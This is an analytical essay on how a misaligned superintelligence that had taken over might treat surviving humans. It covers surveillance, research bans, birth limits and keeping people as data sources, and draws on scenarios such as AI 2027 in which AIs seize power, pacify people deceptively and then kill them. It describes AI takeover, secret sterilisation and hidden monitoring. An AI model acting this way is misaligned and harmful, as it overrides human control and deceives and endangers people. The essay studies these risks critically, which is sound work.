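Human governments have never had enough staff to watch everyone closely. In *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models* (2025), Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union points out that nobody would pay police officers to stand guard where almost nothing happens, but that machines might keep watch there instead. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in remarks transcribed by CEO Interviews, estimated that having AI check a frame every ten seconds from all 100 million security cameras in the United States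 would cost $30 billion, and that the cost would fall tenfold each year.

A custodian AI could go much further. One participant in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?* imagined several superintelligent police for every human, and thought they would use few resources compared with people's own bodies. That reasonably answers Soares's worry that monitoring would be difficult, at least once the AI has the industry to build the police. But people watched this closely would have no privacy.

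Some people already have freedom of movement without privacy. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) describes Lao Duan, a Chinese man who was blacklisted because he lost his job and could not repay his loans. He could still visit Beijing, but when a surveillance system recognised his face at a major intersection, a billboard displayed his name and ID number and labelled him untrustworthy. A custodian AI might be more discreet, looking only for signs of a rival and keeping everything else to itself. That would spare someone like Lao Duan the public humiliation, but he would still be watched everywhere.

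The AI could also monitor dangerous materials instead of people, as nuclear inspectors do with uranium. A rival superintelligence would probably need a great many chips and a lot of electricity, which are easier to find than a plan in someone's head. If the AI dismantled the chip factories and looked for unexplained heat, it might not have to watch people in their homes. People could then have private lives with simple tools, but they would probably have to accept constant observation to use powerful ones.

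### What else an AI might forbid

The AI would have strong reason to ban work on computing hardware, AI research and perhaps research on new pathogens. Most people would lose little meaningful activity from such a ban, since farmers, cooks and singers could carry on. But a woman who had wanted since childhood to design processors would lose the work she cared about most, and building harmless ones as a hobby would be a poor substitute.

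The ban could also extend to modern medicine and engineering, which need computers. The AI would have to provide these itself, let people use machines it controlled, or leave people without them. According to *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an AI might not bother to hunt down remote communities because they would be no threat, at least until they started to rebuild civilisation. People in such communities might have all five goods in their daily lives, but their descendants could not safely build something like a power grid.

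Travel on Earth would be easier to allow than travel to other stars. The AI could close or empty a few dangerous places, such as old laboratories and weapons stores, and let people wander everywhere else. The nearest other star is about four light years away, so an AI on Earth would learn of trouble there four years late, and its help would take at least another four to arrive. It could send guards with the settlers instead, but it might prefer that nobody went.

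In the discussion of his essay, Soares mentions a future in which humanity is confined to the solar system and "shackled forever to a low tech level". He thinks this is unlikely. The participant who suggested the AI police thought it more likely that people would get a small share of resources, and that the AI could avoid imposing either limit without giving up much. This seems plausible if the police travel with people who leave the solar system.

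Organisations would probably threaten an AI more than friendships would, because building a rival AI would probably take many people. The AI might ignore weddings and football leagues but break up any secretive group of engineers. If it could hear every conversation, it could let even the engineers meet, and it would only need to step in when they ordered parts for a rival. Having fewer people to watch is one possible reason for it to limit births.

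### Whether the restrictions would ease

The danger from humans should shrink as the AI's lead grows. Christiano argues in the same discussion that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources on security and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humanity. He thinks a weak AI is more likely to kill people for its own safety, because it might have no other reliable way to stop them. Nesov similarly argues in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that once an AI's advantage was large enough to cover any danger people might pose later, it could easily spare the resources to let them flourish, including those needed to keep the rest of the world safe from "humanity's foibles".

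In the invented example, the AI would stop watching people travel if every risk fell tenfold, because unwatched travel would then be worth 0.6 to it and watched travel only about 0.5.

The AI's possible loss would also shrink over time. Just after a takeover, a rival on Earth might be able to seize everything the custodian could ever have. Once the custodian's probes had left for other galaxies at close to the speed of light, a rival that started later could not overtake them. If the rival could take only the solar system, the custodian would lose one star out of about 4 × 10^20. An AI that valued people's freedom at a billionth of its resources would value it about 400 billion times as much as that star, so it would have no reason to restrict people even if a rival were certain to appear. The rival might still chase the probes and fight for the stars behind them, or try to corrupt the custodian's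 distant machines by radio, but an AI that expected to meet aliens would need defences against such attacks anyway.

The strictest controls would probably fall on people alive at the time of the takeover, who would remember how to build AIs and might still have the equipment. Their great-grandchildren might live under much lighter controls, but that depends on the AI valuing the freedoms it had taken away. An AI that cared about people's travel but not their privacy would keep watching them until the danger no longer justified the effort of running the sensors, which might never happen.

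### Pleasant treatment as a security measure

An AI can also make people less dangerous by keeping them happy. Someone with a good house, an enjoyable life and a devoted companion has a lot to lose in a revolt. Even an AI that placed no value on human lives might therefore treat people well as long as killing them was riskier than keeping them happy.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, tell a story in which two AI systems seize the internet and many of the world's robots and announce that they are in control. A substantial minority of people accept them as a government, and their side wins a world war that kills a large part of humanity. The AIs make the survivors' lives pleasant and entertaining. To prevent further conflict, they also provide AI companions, and many people fall in love with these companions.

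The AIs build enough robots to run the economy without humans. Nobody notices, because people no longer have the power to investigate security matters. The AIs then harvest the survivors and all other life as fuel and building material for new machines.

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, has a similar ending. By late 2029, people either go through the motions of their old jobs or live on a luxurious basic income. Everyone knows the AIs could overpower them. In the passage that Vitalik Buterin quotes in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), the AI builds factories and solar panels around people for about three months, finds them "too much of an impediment", and in mid-2030 kills nearly all of them with biological weapons. Buterin doubts this would be so easy if people had powerful AI of their own to defend them, but a custodian that feared rivals would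 be unlikely to let them have it.

Both stories show why good treatment would be weak evidence of good intentions. People in the pleasant months before the end would see much the same things as people at the start of a lasting arrangement. But the stories are illustrations and don't show that pacification is likely. Critch and Tsimerman offer theirs as one possibility among several.

Pacified people would probably have more of some of the five goods than others. The AI would have a reason to prefer that people confide in AI companions rather than human friends, because friends could conspire against it. It could offer endless entertainment but would be wary of serious work that gave people skills or influence. It would also watch everyone to find out who was restless.

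As the AI grew stronger, its reasons for treating people well would matter more. Once people were harmless to it, an AI that valued their freedom could relax its controls, but one that had only been keeping them quiet would no longer need to please them.

### Freedom at a master's pleasure

Even an AI that lifted every restriction on humans could reimpose them all the next day. In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that people in this position would not be free. He relies on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices as it pleases, without having to respect the other's interests. A dog allowed to roam the house is still a pet, because its owner can confine it at any time. Sparrow is writing about friendly AIs, so his objection applies at least as strongly to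 a misaligned one.

Sparrow considers several ways a friendly AI might avoid dominating people. It could interfere only for their own good, but a benevolent dictator does that too. It could ask people what they wanted and do it, but if it stopped listening, they could not overthrow it as citizens can overthrow a government. Sparrow thinks even a guarantee that the AI would never want to harm people would not make them free, because it would still be able to act against their interests.

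Reforming the AI's rules would not solve this problem. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) compares a superintelligence with an independent central bank, which is acceptable partly because legislators can change its mandate and sometimes do. A right to overrule a superintelligence would mean little if people could not use it in practice.

Sparrow expects people to pander to the AI and to find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it will react. An AI that followed the security rule would give them good reason to worry, because they would be free to travel only as long as its estimate of the danger stayed low, and they could neither see nor dispute that estimate.

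The usual reply is that unused power doesn't make anyone less free. *Domination and Freedom* (Boccacci, 2023) discusses the philosopher Matthew Kramer's example of a giant who could subjugate her whole village but hates the idea and goes to live in distant hills. It seems odd to say that she makes the villagers unfree. But there is practically no chance that she will ever interfere, whereas an AI following the security rule would be ready to interfere whenever the danger from humans rose. The AI would be more like the giant if it had spread so far that nothing people did could hurt it.

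Boccacci's own view lies between Kramer's and Sparrow's. He argues that domination need not reduce how much people are free to do, but that it makes their freedom worth less. Dominated people lack the standing of free citizens, may start deferring to their master without being asked, and find it harder to plan. In one of his examples, a slave can have lunch now and coffee later, which is worth 20 to her, or coffee now and lunch later, which is worth 17. If her master calls her away after the first, she gets only 5 from lunch or 7 from coffee, so she may choose coffee first in case he calls. With these numbers, coffee first is the better choice only if the chance of his calling is above 60%, and she may have no way of knowing that chance.

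In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) replies to Sparrow that the same argument would give people a reason to want God not to exist. He suggests that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with a power that interferes only when it is right to do so, for instance to stop a decadent humanity from destroying alien civilisations. He is not confident that a real AI would meet this standard. An AI that restricted people to protect its own power would be unlikely to meet it.

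Republican theorists can also accept that some dominated people are freer than others. Pettit (2026) writes in *Domination and Subordination* that domination reduces freedom by degrees in modern versions of the theory, although Roman thought treated a slave as wholly unfree, however much the master let him do.

Sparrow mainly argues against building a superintelligence, though he allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. After a takeover, nobody would ask for their agreement. The woman of fifty alone in her clean, warm rooms would be dominated, and so would a woman who could marry, quarrel with her neighbours and sail across an ocean for as long as the AI allowed it. Almost anyone would rather be the second woman, even knowing that the AI could stop her.

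## How many people would be kept and whether they could have children

A custodian AI could let people marry and travel but forbid them to have children. It might look after eight billion people for the rest of their lives and allow no births, so that humanity ended with them. An AI that cared about individuals might accept that outcome. One that cared only about the species might instead house a few hundred people, let them have children, and let everyone else die.

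### The smallest population that could last

Researchers who study voyages to other stars have estimated how few people could sustain a healthy population without newcomers. Marin and Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the minimal crew*, simulated a 6,300-year trip to the planet Proxima Centauri b on a ship with room for 500 people. For each year, their program determined who died, paired men and women at random, and used chance to determine whether each pair had a child. Relatives could not have children together, and a disaster in year 2500 killed 30% of the crew. In 100 runs for each starting number, about half of the voyages that began with 50 people succeeded, and all of those that began with 98 did.

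Marin and Beluffi call 98 a lower limit because their program leaves out mutation, natural selection and genetic drift (the random loss of gene variants). In *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (2014), the anthropologist Cameron Smith used population genetics formulas and computer models to estimate how many people a voyage of only five generations would need. He found that the population would need 14,000 to 44,000 people to stay healthy despite some inbreeding and at least one severe catastrophe, and he recommended 40,000.

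Smith and Marin later worked together on *World ships* (Hein et al., 2020), which concludes that a few hundred people could in theory last for centuries if they chose partners carefully, but that their position would be precarious until their numbers grew. It suggests villages of about 1,000 people that travel together and intermarry. Even a village of that size died out in one simulation, after a random catastrophe left too few people of the right age and sex to form couples.

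A superintelligence could store eggs and sperm or repair harmful genes, so it could probably manage with fewer than 98 people, and genetics might set almost no minimum. But people in such a small society would have few potential partners. If 100 people were spread evenly between birth and the age of 80, a woman of 30 would find about six men within five years of her age, and some of them would be married or related to her. A gay man might find no potential partner at all. In a population of 40,000, the woman would find about 2,500 men in that age range.

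A tiny society would also have little variety. *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (Salotti, 2020) compared the hours of work needed to survive on Mars with the hours settlers could supply, and found that at least 110 people would be needed. They would run as few industries as possible and keep sport, culture and entertainment to a minimum. An AI could do the mining and farming for the people it kept, but with only one choir, for example, anyone who fell out with its members would have no other to join.

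People in such a small group also could not have children freely. Marin and Beluffi's crew could conceive only between the ages of 32 and 40, and only while the ship was less than 90% full. The researchers first tried a fixed rule of about two children per woman, but a crew of 150 died out a tenth of the way through the journey, and a crew of 14,000 died out in around 1,300 years. An AI would have to manage births closely if it kept only a hundred people, but it could let people find their own partners if it kept 40,000.

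### Why a fixed allotment implies a limit

An AI that kept everyone might eventually have too many people. At 1% a year, about half the world's peak growth rate in the 1960s, a population grows roughly 21,000-fold in 1,000 years. If an allotment of energy can support N people, a population that starts at P and grows at a yearly rate g will fill it after

ln(N / P) / ln(1 + g) years

The table applies this to eight billion people who use 500 watts each, slightly more than the lowest estimate for decent living.

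| Energy set aside for humans | People it could support | Years to fill it at 1% growth | Years to fill it at 0.1% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 350 trillion | 1,100 | 10,700 |
| A thousandth of the Sun's output | 8 × 10^20 | 2,500 | 25,300 |
| The Sun's whole output | 8 × 10^23 | 3,200 | 32,200 |

A larger allotment would make surprisingly little difference if the population kept growing. At 1% growth a year, an allotment a million times larger would last only about 1,400 years longer, and halving everyone's energy use would add 70 years. Settling other stars would not solve the problem either. After about 5,800 years, people would need the output of 100 billion Suns, but light takes roughly 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so most of its stars would still be out of reach.

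On Earth, people would reach practical limits sooner. If they kept growing their food on farms, they would run out of land in about 190 years, since giving the present population a decent life already takes about 15% of it. If they made their food in factories instead, after about 600 years their waste heat would equal 1% of the sunlight reaching Earth, and the planet would warm noticeably.

An AI that gave humans a fixed amount of resources, however large, could not guarantee every person a decent share and also let the population grow forever.

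### Whether people would reach the limit

Current birth rates suggest that the human population might not grow at all. According to Our World in Data's *Which countries have fertility rates above or below the “replacement level”?*, women worldwide had almost five children on average in 1950 and now have 2.2, close to the 2.1 that keeps a population steady. The figure is about 1 in China and 0.8 in South Korea. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports on a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who think the world has already fallen below replacement and expect its population to peak in 2056. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) expects a later peak, but gives an 80% chance that it will come this century.

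Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, find that two-thirds of people live in countries with below-replacement fertility, and that where women's lifetime number of children has fallen low, it has not recovered. If women everywhere averaged 1.5 children, each generation would be about 71% as large as the one before, and a population of eight billion would shrink to roughly 100,000 after 1,000 years.

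An AI that wanted the species to continue would then have to raise the birth rate. Geruso and Spears observe that policies to encourage births can change yearly birth rates a lot but have little effect on how many children women have over their lives. An AI that found payments ineffective might pressure people to have children, or grow children from stored cells.

But even if the average birth rate is low, some groups may keep having large families. A million people growing at 1% a year would number eight billion after about 900 years. Their descendants would have to keep having large families all that time, which is far from certain because birth rates have fallen in so many cultures.

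Longer lives would also make the population larger. If the AI's medicine prevented all deaths, a population in which women averaged 1.5 children would grow to about four times its original size and then stop growing, because each generation would be three-quarters as large as the last. If women averaged more than two children, it would grow without limit.

An AI that kept people on an intact Earth could wait a century or more before deciding whether to limit births. If it kept them in a shelter that was already full, it would have to decide as soon as births outnumbered deaths.

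### Ways of limiting births

The AI could give people a fixed supply of energy and let them divide it among themselves. Suppose a settlement of 1,000 people receives 8.6 megawatts, enough for each of them to live as Americans do. If the population grows by 1% a year, each person's share will fall to the minimum for decent living in about 290 years. The residents could foresee this and debate whether to live in smaller homes or have fewer children.

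This leaves them the most self-government, but a majority could still limit everyone else's freedom to have children. If everyone gets an equal share of the energy, a couple with six children leaves less for the neighbours. If each family passes on its own share instead, each of the six children gets a third of what each parent had. After three generations of such families, an American's 8,600 watts would shrink to about 320, too little for a decent life. The AI would then have to let children suffer for their ancestors' choices or break its own rule.

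Birth permits would control numbers more precisely. People could have a child when there was room, so a couple might wait years for someone else to die. If the AI let an elected council issue the permits, people would keep some say over who waited. The number of permits would also have to change with circumstances. A strict limit of one child per couple would make each generation half the size of the last, and a population of eight billion would die out within 33 generations.

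Any permit system also has to deal with pregnancies that break the rules. In Marin and Beluffi's simulation, women who are already pregnant when the ship reaches its threshold may give birth, because forced abortions would cause social tension. An AI could also allow these births and issue fewer permits the next year.

China's one-child policy, which applied to about 500 million women, shows how birth permits can work in practice. Hemminki, Wu and colleagues (2005) explain in *Illegal births and legal abortions* that a pregnancy was legal only if the family met the eligibility rules and, in some places, the pregnancy also fitted within a local quota. In those places, an eligible woman's pregnancy could still be illegal because her neighbours had used up the quota.

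Researchers disagree about how much China's one-child policy reduced births. *How does the two-child policy affect the sex ratio at birth* credits it with preventing 400 million births. But in *The Evolution of China's One-Child Policy and Its Effects on Family Outcomes*, Zhang (2017) points out that fertility had already dropped sharply under an earlier campaign, and that market reforms began at almost the same time as the policy. *Assessing the impact of the "one-child policy" in China* compares China with a statistical model of the country without birth controls, and attributes much more of the fall in fertility to the milder campaign of the 1970s than to the one-child rule.

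The harm to families is easier to see. Officials forced women to have abortions and sterilisations, parents hid children from the authorities, and some couples lost their only child when they were too old to have another. Many parents who could have only one child wanted a son. About 105 boys are naturally born for every 100 girls, but in China the number reached roughly 120 in the 2000s, which left many men unable to find wives. Extended families also shrank, because a child whose parents are both only children has no aunts, uncles or first cousins.

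Some of these effects outlasted the rule. China ended its one-birth limit in 2015, yet births stayed low, and its 2020 census suggests that the policy also led the next generation of women to have fewer children. The government now wants more babies, but Guo, Yi and Zhang (2026) argue in *From Birth Control to Pronatalism* that financial incentives are not enough without a better understanding of the social and institutional forces behind people's decisions. If an AI restricted births for fifty years and then stopped, people might go on having few children, and the AI could take this as proof that they had never wanted more.

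Unlike China's officials, an AI could make everyone infertile without asking and restore their fertility later. If it restored fertility to anyone who wanted a child, people would lose control over their own bodies but could still have the families they chose, and nobody would have an unwanted pregnancy. If the AI decided who could conceive, nobody could evade its permit system, so there would be no forced abortions, but parents also couldn't have children in secret.

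The AI could even limit births in secret. A couple who had tried to conceive for ten years might blame their own bodies, or each other. People couldn't campaign against the policy as they could against a law, because they wouldn't know it existed.

Forbidding all births would be the simplest method to run, but the hardest on family life. Parents without grandchildren would never have any. Schools would eventually teach their last class, and decades later even the youngest people would be old, with only machines to look after them. People could govern themselves until near the end, but they would have nobody to hand their institutions to. If the AI had stopped ageing, they could keep their friends and their work indefinitely, but anyone who had put off having a family would never be able to have one.

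### Caring about the living but not the unborn

An AI that cared only about people already alive, as in Soares's "ultimately-childless" future, could forbid births without ill will. The philosopher Jan Narveson drew a similar distinction, holding that it is morally good to make existing people happy but morally neutral to create happy people.

The blogger Scott Alexander gives another example in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), his response to Elon Musk's proposal for an AI that would protect humans because it was extremely curious. He imagines developers who reward an AI whenever it acts curious. It explores ruins and distant moons and passes every test they set. But it may have become curious only about things that exist. Once in power, it might ban people from having children, because children who don't exist yet don't interest it and would only complicate matters. During training,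 the developers could not have told it apart from an AI that wanted to know how people's grandchildren would turn out.

Alexander offers this as one of many ways training could go wrong, and doesn't estimate how likely it is. Many living people want children, so it seems that an AI that gave that wish its full weight would have to care about whether they could have them. But the AI might weigh the wish against the consequences of granting it. If people keep having children, its obligations may never end. If it allows no births and people still age, its obligations end within about a century, and it can then use Earth's sunlight for something else.

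Many pet owners also neuter cats they love, partly because they would feel responsible for the kittens. But a woman, unlike a cat, may have wanted children since she was a girl, and an AI that sterilised her to avoid caring about somebody new would be overriding one of her strongest wishes.

### How zoos decide which animals breed

Zoos look after populations as well as individual animals, and the two aims can conflict. For many species, a coordinator records each animal's parents in a studbook and uses it to work out how closely the animals are related. Animals with few relatives get priority for breeding, and a zoo may send one abroad to mate. A common goal is to preserve 90% of the founders' genetic diversity for 100 years. Keepers give contraceptives to animals whose genes are already common, or keep males and females apart.

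Marin and Beluffi note that 25 carefully matched breeding pairs can sustain a laboratory colony's genetic diversity almost indefinitely. They think this could work for humans too, but that imposing it on a crew would be morally questionable.

Some zoos let more animals breed and kill the surplus. In February 2014, Copenhagen Zoo killed Marius, a healthy young giraffe, because the European breeding programme already had enough animals with similar genes. Other zoos had offered to take him, but Copenhagen wanted places in the programme to go to giraffes with rarer genes. The zoo also argued that breeding and culling was better than contraception, which can have side effects and deprives animals of the chance to raise young.

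Marius's keepers wanted the giraffe population to stay healthy and the adults to raise young, and they were willing to kill a young animal for this. An AI with the same priorities could let a couple raise a son and then kill him when he was nearly grown because it had enough people with his genes. It would have plenty of room for him if it kept humans on an intact Earth, but in a shelter built for a few hundred, he might be taking the place of someone it considered more valuable.

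## Whether keeping humans as a source of data means letting them live naturally

An AI might also keep people to learn from them. This would be a narrow motive, one that concerns a single feature of humans and not their lives as a whole. Those who find it reassuring expect the AI to act like a naturalist watching birds from a hide, because disturbing people would ruin what it wanted to observe.

### Musk's curious AI

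Elon Musk relied on this motive when he launched his AI company, xAI, in 2023. *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* quotes his prediction that a maximally curious AI would be "pro-humanity", because a universe with humans is more interesting than one without, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

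Musk still made this argument in a 2026 interview with Patel, basing it on xAI's mission to understand the universe. An AI with that mission, he argued, would want to see where humanity goes, and so would want it to continue. He said that killing everyone would free enough resources for only a tiny number of extra robots, all much like the existing ones, and the AI would lose whatever it could have learned from people. Musk presents this as probable and doesn't expect people to control such an AI. When Patel objected that humans also try to understand the universe but don't help chimpanzees spread, Musk replied that humans have made protected zones for them.

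Musk again compared humans to chimpanzees in a conversation with his biographer Walter Isaacson, released in October 2026. According to the Chinese version in 钛媒体's *马斯克最新访谈*, he said that a curious AI would foster humanity to see what it became. He also said that a superintelligence would probably not care about people and might leave them in their habitat, as humans leave chimpanzees in the jungle. An AI that ignored people would collect no data from them, whereas a curious one would watch them closely and might have reasons to interfere.

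Musk's point about extra robots deserves more consideration than it usually gets, because sparing Earth might take less than a billionth of an AI's resources. People would only have to be more interesting than whatever else the AI would do with its last billionth. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that an AI that wanted variety could make its robots different from one another. He also doubts that leaving humans alone would be the best way to make them interesting. An AI could redesign humanity to be as interesting as possible, and he doesn't think the people in it would enjoy that.

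### Why curiosity might not favour flourishing

Scott Alexander sums up his reply to Musk by saying that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity is rarely good for the flies.

His first worry is that the AI might find suffering more interesting than flourishing. If it found both interesting, it could let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Or it might prefer to keep people in tanks and poke them to see what happened. The control group is the most troubling possibility because an AI could choose it without any cruelty, simply as good experimental method. An AI that wanted to know what friendship does for people would learn little if everybody had friends, so it would have a reason to keep some people without them, like the woman of fifty alone in her clean, warm rooms.

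Even an AI that was interested in human flourishing might lose interest once it had learned how humans flourish. Alexander points out that scientists have occasionally built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats, but after seeing what happened, they went back to experiments such as timing how long a rat struggles before it drowns.

Keeping a society intact may also be an inefficient way to study it. The AI could dissect a few thousand people, work out the basic principles and run simulations. The simulated people might be as crude as the citizens in the computer game SimCity, who have little more than preferences about traffic. Alexander expects a maximally curious superintelligence to scan everyone, destroy their bodies because they are inconvenient, run its simulations, and eventually take Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

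After a thousand years of studying humans, the AI might find other creatures more interesting and replace humans with intelligent lizard-people. Musk has a partial answer, since an AI with billions of planets could put the lizard-people on another one. This answer is weaker if the AI's curiosity is unlike a human's. Alexander imagines an AI that finds fingerprints fascinating and food dull, so it grows a trillion fingers in vats and feeds everyone sludge. An AI that judged how interesting things are by their complexity might prefer random noise to people, and one that was curious only about things that already exist might forbid people to have children.

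Wanting to understand something can even be a reason to destroy it. Mowshowitz observes that humanity's future is easiest to predict if humanity has no future. In one of Alexander's examples, an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system meets this goal by removing all the atoms, so that there are no positions left to learn.

Alexander admits that his piece is overdramatic, and some of these AIs are curious only in a very odd sense. But his points about control groups and simulation don't depend on odd definitions of curiosity, because they describe what human scientists do when they can.

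Yudkowsky and Soares make the argument about efficiency more general in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, another of their online supplements. They argue that an AI that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because "happy, healthy, free humans" are an inefficient means of producing truths. They also doubt that developers could create such an AI. When xAI told its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate, Grok called itself "MechaHitler". This shows that instructions can control a present-day model only loosely, but it is little evidence of what a superintelligence would want.

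An AI might instead value people as relics of its own history. In the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it could preserve people's brains, or store a file recording how their atoms were once arranged. The AI wouldn't need to keep people alive to have such records, and it could sell copies of the records to aliens.

### What only free people could show

The best case for natural living is that captivity would destroy some of the data an AI might want. Suppose it wants to know how grain prices behave after a bad harvest. It would learn more from a market in which farmers owned the grain, families needed it, and nobody knew whether the next harvest would fail too than from asking people in a shelter what they would pay, since they would have nothing at stake. If the AI promised to feed everyone, the price would no longer reflect the same need and uncertainty.

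Languages and cultures would be just as hard to study in captivity. Children change the language they inherit partly by talking to each other, and the changes build up over generations. A child who learned to speak from an AI might pick up the AI's habits, and people who founded a religion in a laboratory might base its beliefs on their life there.

An AI could have practical uses for data on how humans live naturally. If it expected to meet aliens, humanity might be its only example of a civilisation that developed without a designer. A human history that the AI had steered would be a poorer guide to the aliens' history.

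To answer questions like these, the AI would have to leave people most of the five goods. They would need real communities, work that mattered to them, children to pass things on to, and the freedom to leave a failing town for a better one. But it could answer many other questions without letting anyone live naturally.

| What the AI wants to know | What would answer it | What lives this requires |
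|---|---|---|
| How a human brain works | Scans and tissue from a few thousand people | None after the scan |
| What a past society believed | Records | None |
| How people respond to hunger or isolation | Controlled experiments on small groups | Bad lives for some of them |
| Which diet makes people live longest | Similar people in uniform conditions | Little more than subsistence |
| How a language changes | A community left alone for generations | Fairly natural lives for thousands |
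| How a large economy behaves | Many people with property and something to lose | Fairly natural lives for millions |
| Where humanity would go by itself | Everyone, on an intact Earth | Natural lives for all, under observation |

Only the last three rows give an AI a reason to let people live naturally, and only while it can't simulate a society accurately. Soon after a takeover, it might have too little computing power for that, and getting the data from living people might well take fewer resources. That would change as its computing power grew. Even at the highest estimate Restrepo cites for the computing power needed to simulate a brain, a computer with a billionth of the capacity he thinks possible in the long run could simulate the whole population for about 40 million centuries every second.

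The AI would still need some living people to check that its early simulations were accurate. After that, simulations would have a great advantage over a free humanity, which has only one history, because the AI could run the twentieth century a thousand times with one election changed. If the simulations were detailed enough to contain minds, the people in them might live as naturally as anyone today, but the AI could end the simulations whenever it had its answer.

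### How many people and for how long

Researchers can learn a great deal about individuals from a small sample. If an AI asked n randomly chosen people a yes-or-no question, its margin of error would be roughly 1/√n. A thousand people would give it an answer to within about 3 percentage points, and a million to within 0.1. Asking all eight billion would barely improve on that, so an AI that wanted facts about individuals would have little reason to keep most people alive.

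An AI that wanted to learn about societies would need to keep more people, but it would also have a reason to divide them. One world economy is a single observation, however many people take part in it. Eight billion people in isolated societies of 40,000, the number Smith recommended for a starship, would provide 200,000 observations. The AI could give each society different laws or weather and compare the results. It would have to stop people from moving between societies, because migrants would carry ideas with them and spoil the comparison. People in the luckier societies could have friends, families and serious work, but none of them would be free to leave.

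How long this would last depends on how quickly the AI ran out of things to learn. Suppose the first year's data are worth 1,000 times as much to it as any other use of the same resources, and the value of a year's data halves every decade. After about 100 years, the AI would do better to use the resources for something else. If the first year's data were worth a million times as much, people would gain only another century.

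The value of human data might not fall so steadily, since people keep inventing things. An AI interested in how societies work in general could eventually learn enough, much as a good analyst could work out football after a few seasons. But it could stay interested indefinitely if it wanted to know what happens to humanity in particular, like a fan who follows one club. Musk seems to have this second kind of curiosity in mind when he says that the AI will want to see what people become. It would protect people better than a general interest in societies, although the AI might also find human crises interesting.

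### Observation and neglect

An AI that kept humans as a source of data would have to watch them, even if it otherwise left their lives alone. It would learn more from diaries, quarrels and confessions than from public speeches, so some of its best data would come from the parts of life that people most want to keep private. Because people behave differently when they know they are being watched, the AI would also have a reason to hide its sensors and keep people believing they were alone. They might feel as free as anyone does today, but they would be badly wrong about their situation, since the AI would be watching every part of their lives.

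An observer who wants natural data also has a reason not to help. From 1932 to 1972, the United States Public Health Service studied hundreds of Black men with syphilis in and around Tuskegee, Alabama. It left them untreated to follow the natural course of the disease, even after penicillin became the standard cure. The men lived at home with their families and could marry and work. An AI that wanted to see how a civilisation copes with plague might likewise withhold a cure for centuries.

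### Laboratory animals as a test

Scientists who keep mice want valid data from them and have almost complete power over them. If the need for valid data were enough to protect captives, we would expect laboratory mice to live well.

Researchers use at least 120 million mice and rats a year and keep most of them in cages the size of a shoebox, with food, water, bedding and little else. Rodents want more than this and will cross an electrified grid to reach a running wheel. Mice may push weights heavier than themselves to get into a larger cage with more to do.

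*Conventional laboratory housing increases morbidity and mortality in research rodents* (Cait, Cait and colleagues, 2022) pooled 214 studies that compared ordinary cages with "enriched" ones, which had additions such as running wheels, nesting material or things to gnaw and explore. The studies covered 6,495 animals, many of which researchers had given a disease. All five diseases in the analysis were more severe in the ordinary cages, by amounts ranging from 0.71 standard deviations for cancer to 1.24 for signs of depression, a very large difference.

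Animals in ordinary cages also had a 48% higher risk of death at any given time, and their median survival was about 9% shorter. That difference is larger than the effect of some well-known life-extending drugs. Resveratrol raises median survival by about 4%, and metformin raises mean lifespan by about 6%. The animals were compared with others in better cages, not with wild mice, many of which die young from cold and predators.

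Only about a third of the studies reported that the people measuring the results did not know how each animal had lived, and many studies counted cagemates as independent cases. Cait and colleagues argue that neither fault can explain effects this large. They could not tell which additions to a cage helped most.

So the housing affects the data. Two researchers quoted in *Using Mice to Model Human Disease* (2022) say that every study in such cages has an "uncontrolled vivarium experiment" running beside it. Scientists may think they are measuring a healthy mouse when they are measuring a cold, stressed one. Researchers often report that enrichment makes animals grow more new brain cells, but *The IMPROVE Guidelines* (2017) suggests it would be more accurate to report that standard cages cause a deficit, since every cage is poorer than the wild.

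### Why laboratories have been slow to change

There is little evidence that better housing makes data from laboratory animals more variable, although the usual scientific defence of plain cages is that they make results more uniform. Ratuski and Weary (2022), in *Environmental Enrichment for Rats and Mice Housed in Laboratories*, reviewed 29 earlier reviews and found that 14 raised the concern about variability. Neither an analysis of 281 studies nor Cait and colleagues found an increase.

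Standard cages do not guarantee consistent results either. In one experiment, three laboratories tested the same strains of mice under the same protocol, but six of the eight outcomes still differed between laboratories. Critics use the term "standardisation fallacy" for the belief that standard housing makes findings reproducible. A result that holds only in one kind of cage may not be reproduced in another laboratory, so some researchers now recommend deliberately varying the conditions.

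Other reasons concern the keepers more than the data. *Effects of Cage Enrichment on Behavior, Welfare and Outcome Variability* (2018) attributes the design of mouse housing mainly to economy, ease of handling, hygiene and standardisation. Of the reviews that Ratuski and Weary examined, 14 mentioned money and 14 mentioned practical problems such as extra work. Some people also asked for more evidence when it already existed. For example, studies had shown that ordinary rat cages are too low, but when researchers interviewed laboratory staff and others about cage height, many resisted taller cages, citing a lack of evidence. In a separate survey, 95% of laboratory vets rated mouse welfare as acceptable to excellent.

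There seems to be no worldwide count of the laboratories that have improved their housing. *Mouse breeding facilities in Argentina* (2022) found that the facilities it surveyed commonly add enrichment to their cages, though 28% keep certain categories of mice alone. Elsewhere, even studies of housing often leave out details of the conditions. Two-thirds of those that Cait and colleagues pooled didn't adequately describe their ordinary cages.

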